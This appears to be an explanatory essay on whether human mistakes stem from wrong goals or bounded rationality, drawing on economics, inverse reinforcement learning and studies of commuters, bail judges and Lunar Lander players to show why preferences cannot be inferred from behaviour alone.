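# Wrong Goal or Bounded Rationality: How to Explain Human Mistakes, and What the Explanation Means for Helping

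## What does it mean to blame a mistake on the goal or on the decision process?

People sometimes seem to act against their own interest. They save little for old age, keep taking a slow route to work, or put all their savings into one company's shares. There are two kinds of explanation for such behaviour. A wrong-goal explanation is that the person wants something other than what would be good for them. A bounded-rationality explanation is that the person wants the right thing but falls short of it because they lack information, time, memory or self-control. Economists, cognitive scientists and researchers in artificial intelligence use both. The choice between them matters to anyone who wants to help, because trying to correct a person's beliefs does nothing for them if those beliefs were already right.

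Much of the debate started in economics. Revealed preference theory, which dates to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, constructs a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) from what the person buys at given prices and income. As Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) point out in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, economists usually assume that the preferences that fit the choices are also the person's true interests, which would mean that nobody ever makes a mistake.

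Herbert Simon doubted that real people could do the calculations this requires. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described a chooser who works with a simplified model of the situation and settles for a satisfactory result. For example, a house seller who considers $15,000 acceptable takes an offer that reaches that price, without working out what the best possible offer might be. Simon also applied the idea to chess. Sixteen moves in the middle game can be played in roughly 10²⁴ legal ways, but searching for a move that was clearly good enough meant examining fewer than 100 lines of play. The name "bounded rationality" came two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

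Computer scientists have approached the question through inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because nobody knows in advance what rewards drive a human or an animal. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell gave methods for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal, and found that a large set of reward functions typically fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that cognitive scientists who study how people guess one another's goals work on much the same problem,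 which they call inverse planning. The link to economics is even closer, since *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats revealed preference as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Goals, planners and beliefs

A reward function, or objective, is a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents what a person is trying to achieve. A policy describes what the person does in each situation. The planner is the process, including its flaws, that turns the objective into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. An observer can see only π, so explaining a mistake means inferring both R and p from it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour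 alone is never enough to do this. The observer also has to make a normative assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error.

What would a planner without flaws do? Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, the standard recipe for acting well over time:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

In situation s, the person considers each available action a. For each situation s′ that might follow, they add the immediate reward r to the value V of continuing from s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. They weight each sum by the probability P of s′, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues alter this procedure one part at a time. They call a planner irrational if, for at least one reward function, it returns a policy with lower expected value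 than the best policy. The difference in value is the policy's regret.

The main forms of bounded rationality each spoil a different piece of the recipe:

- Random noise: the person does not reliably take the action with the highest total, and sometimes picks a worse one.
- False belief: the person's internal model, meaning what they believe about how their actions change the world, contains the wrong probabilities.
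- Limited planning: the person counts only the next few steps and gives no weight to anything beyond them.
- Weak self-control: the person gives so much extra weight to rewards close at hand that they abandon plans they made earlier.

The list is not complete. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, models agents with limited memory.

The border between goal and planner isn't always sharp, either. Chan and colleagues also model loss aversion, by passing each reward through a function that magnifies losses before the person adds up the rewards. They note that this is equivalent to planning perfectly for a different reward function, even though it looks like a flaw in the planner. The same model therefore describes both someone who misjudges how bad a loss will be and someone who minds losses more.

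### Noisy rationality

Noise is the flaw that formal work on reward learning most often assumes, partly because it fits into one formula. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). For a choice between a bus and a train this becomes:

P(bus) = exp(β · V_bus) / [ exp(β · V_bus) + exp(β · V_train) ]

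The rationality parameter β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%. If the train is better by 1 unit, a person with β = 0.1 takes it on 52% of days, a person with β = 1 on 73%, and a person with β = 3 on 95%. Because β always multiplies the difference in value, we cannot tell from a single choice frequency whether a person has a strong preference and follows it erratically or has a mild preference and follows it closely.

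Jeon and colleagues justify the formula above using Simon's idea of satisfactory results. They assume that an agent's choices are, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward, and assume as little else about the agent as possible (technically, they pick the distribution of choices with maximum entropy). These assumptions lead to the formula, and a wider margin ε means a lower β.

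The formula can describe differences in taste instead of error. Daniel McFadden, who developed it into a tool for forecasting travel, assumed that each traveller picks what suits them, so the percentages reflect differences between travellers. Such a model can predict choices very well while getting the reasons for them wrong. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls testing the method on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would still use buses.

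The formula is an odd model of bounded rationality. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, since the probabilities depend on those values. All the error enters when the person picks. This narrow view of human limits is still the usual one in training language models on human preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes how the standard method treats β as one fixed number that covers all the noise in people's judgments.

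### Three claims that look alike

A person's true objective is the standard for what is good for them, and it is the objective a helper should serve. Their acting objective is the one they pursue through their choices. With these terms, we can distinguish three explanations for an apparent mistake, one of which is that the observer is wrong.

The person may be pursuing a mistaken goal, meaning that the acting objective differs from the true one, though the planner may be flawless. Beshears and colleagues discuss a possible example. Households' savings choices imply that they discount the future by about 5% a year, so a pleasure thirty years away counts for less than a quarter of the same pleasure today. They argue that the only discount that is easy to defend philosophically is the one for the risk of dying first, which was about 0.2% a year for a 40-year-old American. On this view, a household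 could carry out its 5% plan perfectly and still have the wrong goal.

Or the person may be pursuing the right goal badly. Some workers invest all their retirement savings in their employer's stock. Beshears and colleagues cite surveys in which workers, on average, rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund. These workers probably have the same goal as other savers but a false belief about which investment serves it. Sometimes people confirm the mistake themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules.

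The remaining possibility is that the observer has the goal wrong and there was no mistake. In another example from Beshears and colleagues, a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a legitimate preference. An observer who had ranked vanilla higher learns what the child likes, but the choice is not evidence about how the child reasons.

The first and last of these possibilities, a mistaken goal and a misread goal, are easy to confuse because both involve a want that the observer did not expect. They differ in whether satisfying that want is good for the person. The economists' term "revealed preferences" can cause a similar confusion. Revealed preferences are the tastes that would make the observed choices rational, so they reflect errors as well as goals. The worker with too much employer stock may have a revealed preference for risk, even though the worker's acting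 objective includes no liking for risk.

Real data are often consistent with blaming either the goal or the decision process. A household that saves little may forecast its later medical bills accurately but care little about the future, or it may care a great deal about the future but underestimate the bills. Beshears and colleagues concede that a social scientist will find it hard to know which is true. Kőszegi and Rabin go further in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), arguing that a theorist can always redescribe a mistake as the rational pursuit of some odd preference, and that the redescription can preserve or reverse the original conclusion about the person's welfare, depending on the details.

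### The bus and the train

Whether we blame the goal or the decision process can matter a lot. For example, a traveller takes the bus to work on 73% of days and the train on the rest. The train seems better by 1 unit to an observer who has compared the two on speed, price and comfort.

On Reading A, the observer has misjudged the traveller's preference. The traveller likes the bus, which is better for them than the train by 1 unit. They choose with β = 1, so noise accounts for the days they take the train.

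On Reading B, the observer is right that the train is better by 1 unit. But the traveller is relying on an old timetable that makes the bus look 2 units better than it is, so the bus seems better by 1 unit. The traveller again chooses with β = 1.

In both cases the traveller perceives the bus as better by 1 unit, so the formula gives the same share of bus trips, e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73. Watching the traveller for longer under the same conditions would not show which reading is right, because both predict the same behaviour every day.

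The two readings differ on what would help. If a helper books the train, each trip that moves from bus to train leaves the traveller 1 unit worse off under Reading A and 1 unit better off under Reading B. Averaged over all days, the loss or gain is 0.73 units, since the traveller would have taken the train on 27% of them anyway. If the helper instead provides the correct timetable, nothing changes under Reading A, because the traveller had no false belief to correct. Under Reading B, the traveller now sees that the train is better by 1 unit, and the bus share falls to 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. The average gain is about 0.46 units a day, less than from the booking, because the traveller's choices are still somewhat noisy.

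Reading A is a case of the observer's error, and Reading B is a case of bounded rationality. In a third case, Reading C, the traveller has a mistaken goal. The traveller knows the timetable and rides the bus to collect loyalty points, although the points do the traveller no good.

| | A: likes the bus | B: old timetable | C: collects points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for the traveller | Bus, by 1 | Train, by 1 | Train, by 1 |
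| Looks better to the traveller | Bus, by 1 | Bus, by 1 | Bus, by 1 |
| Bus share now | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Bus share with the correct timetable | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Effect of moving one trip from bus to train | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The traveller's response to the correct timetable can distinguish Reading B from the other two, but not A from C, because the traveller behaves the same way in both. A and C differ only on what is good for the traveller.

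Consider next a helper whose model of human error contains noise and nothing else. Dividing the probability of the bus by that of the train gives

P(bus) / P(train) = exp(β · (V_bus − V_train))

For any positive β, this ratio is above 1 exactly when the bus has the higher value. Lowering β moves the bus share towards 50% but never past it, so noise alone cannot make the worse of two options the more frequent choice. A helper who sees 73% cannot tell whether the traveller prefers the bus by 1 unit with β = 1 or by 2 units with β = 0.5, but must conclude in either case that the traveller prefers the bus. If Reading B is true, the helper's model is misspecified, meaning that it does not include the true explanation, and more days of data will only make the helper more confident in the wrong conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as a known failure of the noise assumption, which gives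 wrong results when people repeat the same kind of mistake.

The result applies only to long-run frequencies and to choices between exactly two options. Over ten days, a traveller who prefers the train by 1 unit with β = 1 has about a half-percent chance of taking the bus seven times or more. With the same β, if there are two bus lines and one train, and each bus line is half a unit worse than the train, the buses together will carry 55% of the trips, though each line will carry fewer than the train.

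A limitation can be mistaken for a taste in richer settings too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies drivers with limited attention. For comparison, the study fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumes unlimited attention, and let it explain their driving by adding a bonus reward for visiting patches of ice.

A helper who knows about the old timetable can work out which option the traveller prefers. The traveller acts as if the bus were better by 1 unit, but the timetable accounts for 2 units in favour of the bus, so the train must be better by 1. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue more generally that behaviour can reveal a preference it fails to carry out, provided the observer understands the mistake.

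Something close to Reading B seems to happen on the London Underground. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time and forced many commuters to try other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. Among those who had made exactly the same trip every morning before it, commuters whose journeys were disrupted were more likely than the others to have switched to a different trip a week after normal service resumed. The difference was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers defined disruption, and they think the true figure is near the top of that range. The effect was stronger where the Underground's schematic map distorts distances more, which suggests that these commuters had wanted a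 better journey all along but had a faulty picture of the network.

In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version of their paper, Larcom and colleagues argue that the time and trouble of trying out routes are unlikely to fully explain what they found. If they did, staying with a tolerable route might be no mistake. Most of the commuters with a fixed routine went back to their old trip after the strike. The strike is weaker evidence about them, because some presumably had the best route already and others may just not have found a better one in two crowded days.

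## Can behaviour alone show which explanation is right?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more data would not settle cases like that of the London commuters who went back to their old trips. They imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and how the world responds to each action. This observer can predict every choice, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer would still have to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

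Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour. Given a policy π and an unrelated reward function R, we can define a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the planner and reward function together fit the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that if we can assume any planner, someone who goes to work and pays the rent may want money, want to be poor or want nothing at all.

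To learn anything about R, then, the observer has to know something about p. A follow-up, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), describes the problem in terms of information: the planner and the reward function together contain strictly more of it than the policy does. It also posits that someone who knows both the policy and the planner can deduce the reward function. (This requires a planner that responds to the reward function, which the one in the proof does not.)

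Could a helper who doesn't know the reward function at least play safe? Only to a limited extent. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for programs with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

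The half comes from pairing a reward function with its negative. Suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap, M, between the best and worst policies, and the helper's policy falls short of the best one by x. Under −R the ranking of policies reverses, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the helper falls short of it by M − x. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them must be M/2 or more.

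### Three explanations that always fit

Suppose a traveller always takes the bus on dry mornings and the train on wet ones. A friend might say the traveller wants the faster trip, which is always the train, but underestimates the traffic when the weather is good. In numbers, the train is worth 1 and the bus 0 every morning, and the planner is flawed only on dry days.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of pair, which they call degenerate, that fit this or any other policy:

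- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The traveller wants nothing, and the planner produces "bus when dry, train when wet" regardless.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the traveller in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

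The friend's explanation can also be reversed, so that the traveller wants the slower trip and has a planner that works backwards. The table shows what a helper would book after accepting each pair of goal and planner.

| Explanation | Dry: bus, train | Wet: bus, train | The helper books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's explanation | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Train every day |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
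| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bus when dry, train when wet |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Train when dry, bus when wet |
| Friend's explanation reversed | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Bus every day |

With two kinds of morning and two ways to travel, there are only four fixed booking rules, and each is the best rule under at least one of these explanations. Yet all five explanations predict the traveller's behaviour perfectly. In the greedy pair, the goal accounts for all of the behaviour and the traveller never makes a mistake, while in the anti-greedy pair, the planner accounts for all of it and every choice is a mistake.

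### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the degenerate pairs by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, which is how scientists usually guard against theories that fit any data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the theory.

They argue that a fitting pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") produces the policy from the pair. It also takes only a few lines of code to get from the policy to a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, for example, we take the program for the policy, make it ignore its input, and add a reward of zero. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

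Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity, because it takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function. So however complex the friend's explanation is, a preference for simplicity gives us almost no reason to choose it over one with the exact opposite goal.

Sensible explanations, by contrast, probably need more code because they have to specify how large a person's biases are in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences, but the degenerate pairs don't, because they imply that the person is either never wrong or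 always wrong.

Only part of this is proven. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the friend's explanation is the single character "0" and all its rivals are extremely long. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which conversions like the ones above add no more than some amount c to the length. For those languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum complexity and that reversing a pair changes its complexity by at most c. They leave how small c has to be to intuition.

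Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones. A sensible explanation here is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has managed to formalise. The evidence they give is that these judgements seem to depend on much more than the behaviour being judged. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a famous puzzle involving risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have long tried to derive goals from behaviour without finding a simple method.

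This conjecture could be wrong. If people really do have something like goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's policy might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, since each consists of that program plus a few extra lines. The sensible pair would be very complicated, but so would any program that generates human behaviour. However, the program would need to have parts that we could identify as goals and as errors, and nobody has found a simple way to identify them from the policy. The result about reversed goals seems more secure to me than the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its mirror image is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

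The argument does not cast the same doubt on the laws of physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happened afterwards, but such a list makes no predictions about the next experiment, so physicists can tell it apart from a real law. This test cannot rule out the degenerate pairs, because they predict what the traveller will do in every new situation exactly as well as the friend's explanation does.

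### Why new situations are not enough

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in optimal behaviour is milder. It remains if the person departs from rationality only through a known amount of noise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. If r is one reward function that fits, then so is

r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

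for any function h. We can think of h(s) as a deposit. The person receives it on arriving in situation s and pays it back on leaving, so it makes no plan more attractive than any other. This only works for the probabilities P that went into the formula. If the world starts to respond differently to the person's actions, the deposits and repayments no longer cancel out, and two reward functions that used to imply the same behaviour can imply different behaviour.

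Changing the environment helps to show what a person wants. A commuter who always cuts through a park may like the park or may only want to get to the office quickly. If the city opens a shorter route, the commuter's next choice will help to show which. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity experimental and present a procedure for choosing informative environments to observe. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, such as whether to measure reward on a scale of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, which is harmless because it leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are usually enough to identify the reward if they differ enough in how the world responds to actions or in how much the person discounts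 the future.

All of this assumes that we know the planner. If we don't, a commuter who keeps walking through the park may like the park or may just be slow to change a habit. The new street adds another situation to the policy, but for every reward function there is still some planner that would produce the longer policy.

The test with the bus timetable has the same limitation. Giving a traveller the correct timetable distinguishes a false belief from a liking for buses only if timetables change what people believe and not what they like. Few people would dispute that, but we did not learn it from the traveller's behaviour. It is a normative assumption, and so is any view about which goals are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions because they often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong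 treats attributing preferences as a stance we take to satisfy someone's preferences, whereas other ways of interpreting people serve to predict their behaviour.

Even if we could look inside a person's head, we would need assumptions to interpret what we found. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and must decide whether to call or fold against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have estimated from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. But we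 would have to trust that a variable with a name like "card estimate" really is an estimate based on cards, and a brain doesn't have even labels like that.

### Christiano's "easy" problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from a more practical direction. He asks us to imagine having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the difficulties of collecting and computing with data, but he thinks it is still very hard.

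If a program only has to do what an expert does, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and we can measure accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with the expert's behaviour. But even a perfectly accurate model only lets the program imitate the expert. To do better than the expert, the program has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. That depends on its model of human error, and predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't show whether that model is right.

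Christiano accepts that simple models of error, such as random noise, work well enough in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely, and that the question of what a person "really" wants may not be well defined.

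This is a judgement about difficulty, which is weaker than a proof of impossibility. It also depends on how much the helper is trying to do. A helper who only wants to book a traveller the right train needs to know about the traveller's mistakes with timetables, but can ignore almost everything else about how the traveller thinks.

### What a modest assumption can do

Economists often need surprisingly few assumptions to infer people's rewards from their behaviour. One common approach, which Rawat and Rust describe, is to take the person's beliefs and discount factor as known and to fix the reward of one action in each situation, for instance by setting the reward of doing nothing to zero. If the noise in the choices also has a known form, the observed choices then determine all the other rewards. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model still matches past behaviour perfectly, but the rewards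 it infers are wrong, and it may fail to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Where the goal is obvious, as with a tennis player who is trying to win, researchers can instead assume the goal and infer the person's beliefs.

Another option is to limit how far the person's behaviour can fall short of the best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes such a limit, ε, for each person and finds every reward function consistent with it. For the traveller with the two kinds of morning, a limit of half a unit on any one morning would exclude the anti-greedy explanation, under which the traveller loses a full unit every day. It would also exclude the friend's explanation, under which the traveller loses 1 unit by taking the bus on a dry morning. The indifferent and greedy explanations satisfy any bound, since neither implies any loss. A bound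 like this therefore keeps us from seeing too many mistakes, but not from seeing too few.

### A test on New York judges

The best example I know of a weak assumption doing real work is a study of bail decisions.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024), Rambachan examined how judges in New York City decide which defendants to release before trial. Judges there are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, so a judge who releases risky defendants and detains safer ones seems to be misjudging risk. But the judge may instead have different preferences, or may have learned something in the courtroom that is missing from the records (UChicago Crime Lab, 2024).

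Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, we cannot rule out other explanations for what looks like a judge's mistake. If a judge's preferences can depend on everything in a defendant's file, the judge may tolerate more risk from some kinds of defendant than from others. And because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come to court, we cannot rule out that the judge had private information that predicted this perfectly.

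To get around the first problem, Rambachan assumes that some characteristics affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not the judge's preferences, which economists call an exclusion restriction. For example, preferences might depend on a defendant's race and age but not on their criminal record. The judge would then have a single risk cut-off for all defendants of the same race and age, and would release those whose risk seems to be below it.

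Solving the second problem requires an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so similar defendants come before lenient and strict judges more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants with short records and releases 90, of whom 9 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total is at most 19. Now suppose a strict judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60, of whom 3 fail to appear. Because the two groups are similar, at most 19 of the strict judge's defendants would have failed to appear if all had been released. That leaves at most 16 of the 40 detained, or 40%.

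Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with long records, of the same race and age as the others, and 45% of them fail to appear. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, releasing this group implies a cut-off of at least 45%, while detaining people from the first group implies a cut-off of at most 40%. No single cut-off can explain both decisions, whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom.

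Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who handled 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. There were only about four cases for each combination of characteristics, too few to compare directly, so Rambachan predicted each defendant's risk from the outcomes of defendants whom other judges had released, and sorted defendants into ten risk groups. Rambachan then looked for judges whose released defendants in the riskier half failed to appear more often than their detained defendants in the safer half could have.

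When preferences could depend on race and age, five of the 25 judges (20%) failed the test. The figure was 24% when preferences could depend on race alone or on no characteristics, and 32% when they could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. These results allow for the failures that testing 25 judges will produce by chance. Rambachan's main estimate is that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, but it covers only the 25 busiest of the 265 judges in the sample. Where the data were informative about the kind of mistake, the judges acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants differed less in risk than they really did.

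How much we can learn from this about the judges' beliefs depends on the exclusion restriction. A judge who thinks that people with long records deserve to be in jail, however risky they are, could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. The test also assumes that judges dislike both releasing someone who then fails to appear and detaining someone who would have come to court. This rules out the equivalent of the anti-greedy explanation, in which a judge wants defendants to abscond but keeps making choices that work against that goal. That assumption is easy to accept, but the exclusion restriction about criminal records is more open to question.

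Rambachan suggests defending an exclusion restriction by showing that other researchers commonly make it, that the results hold up under different versions of it, or that legal or social rules govern what judges should care about. The last defence is a normative assumption. It also changes what we mean by a mistake, since a decision can be wrong by the court's standards and still be what the judge wanted. A traveller who rides the bus to collect loyalty points has no such official standard to meet, so a helper who wants to call that a mistake needs some other reason to think the points don't matter.

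## How can a false belief be told apart from an unusual goal?

The rules of a game define what counts as winning, so if someone playing a landing game keeps crashing, we can be fairly sure that they aren't trying to crash. If we assume the player wants to win, their moves are evidence of how they think the controls work.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this into a method. It starts from the idea that people's actions may be poor choices in the real world but nearly the best choices in the world as they imagine it. For example, people often ignore or underestimate inertia when they predict how an object will move. A driver who makes this mistake and skids on an icy road still wanted to stay on the road, just as other drivers do.

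The traveller with the old timetable is in a similar position, but the helper in that example already knew about the timetable. Reddy and colleagues wanted to infer a person's false belief from their actions.

### From moves to beliefs

A made-up game with a single decision shows the basic inference. A soft landing earns 4 points. Firing the engine guarantees a soft landing but uses fuel worth 1 point, so firing is worth 3. Waiting uses no fuel but leads to a soft landing only 25% of the time, so it is worth 1 on average. A player who knows all this and chooses with β = 1 fires 88% of the time.

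Suppose a player fires only 50% of the time. Under the noisy-rationality formula, firing and waiting must look equally good to this player, so waiting must seem worth 3 points. If the player wants the points, they must believe that waiting works 75% of the time.

The last step depends on knowing the goal. A player who knows that waiting works 25% of the time, but values a soft landing at 4/3 points instead of 4, would also fire half the time. That player has nothing to learn about the game and cares less about landing softly.

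Most tasks involve many decisions in a row, so the value of an action also depends on what the person expects to do next. Reddy and colleagues deal with this using the soft Bellman equation, a version of the Bellman equation for people who choose noisily:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is how good action a looks to the person in situation s. The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is noisy rationality with β = 1. The equation is "soft" because V(s) blends the values of all the actions instead of using only the highest. T is the person's internal model, so its probabilities may differ from the real ones.

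The method has three steps:

1. Watch the person do several tasks with known rewards, and record each situation and the action they took in it.
2. Find the internal model T that makes those actions most likely. Each task has its own Q, because the rewards differ, but all the tasks share one T.
3. Use T to interpret what the person does when their goal is unknown.

The second step is the hard one. We can't learn T from what happened after each action, because that reflects how the world really works. We need to know what the person expected to happen, and the only trace of this is the action they chose. But if a program could pick any values it liked for Q, it could explain the actions without learning anything about T. The soft Bellman equation prevents this by requiring Q to follow from the known rewards and T. In practice, Reddy and colleagues turn the requirement into a penalty and have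 the program minimise

− Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ (error in the soft Bellman equation)²

The first sum is small when the recorded actions are likely, and the second is small when Q is consistent with T. The constant ρ sets how much consistency matters.

All of this assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same while the program records their actions. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it awkward to control. It is less reasonable for a beginner.

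### Why one task is not enough

Suppose someone walks to a flag by a strange route. The program could explain every step by assuming the person believes that any step in any direction leads straight to the flag. That explanation fits the behaviour but is useless, and the program may settle on one like it when it has only one task to explain.

Watching the same person walk to other flags helps because the person should expect a step from a given place to have the same result wherever they are going. If they think every step leads to the red flag, we can't explain why they walk differently when they want to reach the blue one.

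Another remedy is to assume that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth. Reddy and colleagues do this by restricting the person's internal model to results that some available action could really produce. Under this assumption, the person may press one button and expect the effect of another, but can't expect to jump across the map.

Reddy and colleagues tried both remedies on simulated people who moved around a grid of 49 squares and had the controls mixed up. One might press "left", for example, without realising that it would move them down. The program recovered their beliefs more accurately when its data included attempts to reach more of the squares. Restricting the possible beliefs helped when a person had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere, but only sometimes helped when the confusion differed from square to square.

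In another simulation, a person used arrow keys to steer an object to a target. The keys changed the object's acceleration, but the person believed that the keys set its speed and that the object had no inertia, so the object swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. An observer who ruled out false beliefs might have concluded that the person enjoyed circling the target. The program correctly inferred that the person was ignoring inertia.

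### Can a program infer goals and beliefs together?

Reddy and colleagues used the grid to test whether a program could skip the tasks with known goals and infer rewards and beliefs together. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumed that the simulated people understood the controls, failed to learn what they wanted. The same program learned accurate rewards when it used the internal model from the known tasks. A variant of an earlier algorithm called SERD, which inferred rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the program that learned the beliefs first.

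A false belief is hard to tell apart from an unusual goal partly because an observer's error about the goal can cancel out an error about the belief. Suppose someone in the middle of a corridor keeps pressing a button with an arrow pointing left. They may want to reach the left-hand door and think the button will take them there, or they may want the right-hand door and think the controls are reversed. Both explanations predict the same button presses, even with the planner fixed. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem in support of their result, but the ambiguity here is narrower because the theorem also allows the planner to vary.

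Learning beliefs from known tasks avoids the problem only if the person pursues the goal we think they do. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) asked how anyone would get a person to pursue a specified reward outside a game. Another argued that goals and beliefs should be learned together, because people who badly misunderstand how something works will usually change what they aim for. This seems partly right. Someone who wrongly thinks a job is out of reach may stop applying for it, and we might then wrongly conclude that they don't want it. The argument is a reason to infer goals and beliefs together, but it doesn't make doing so any easier.

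### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested their method by having people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. After a short practice, twelve people with an average age of 24 played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Some got the help first and others second, so that improvement with practice would not distort the comparison.

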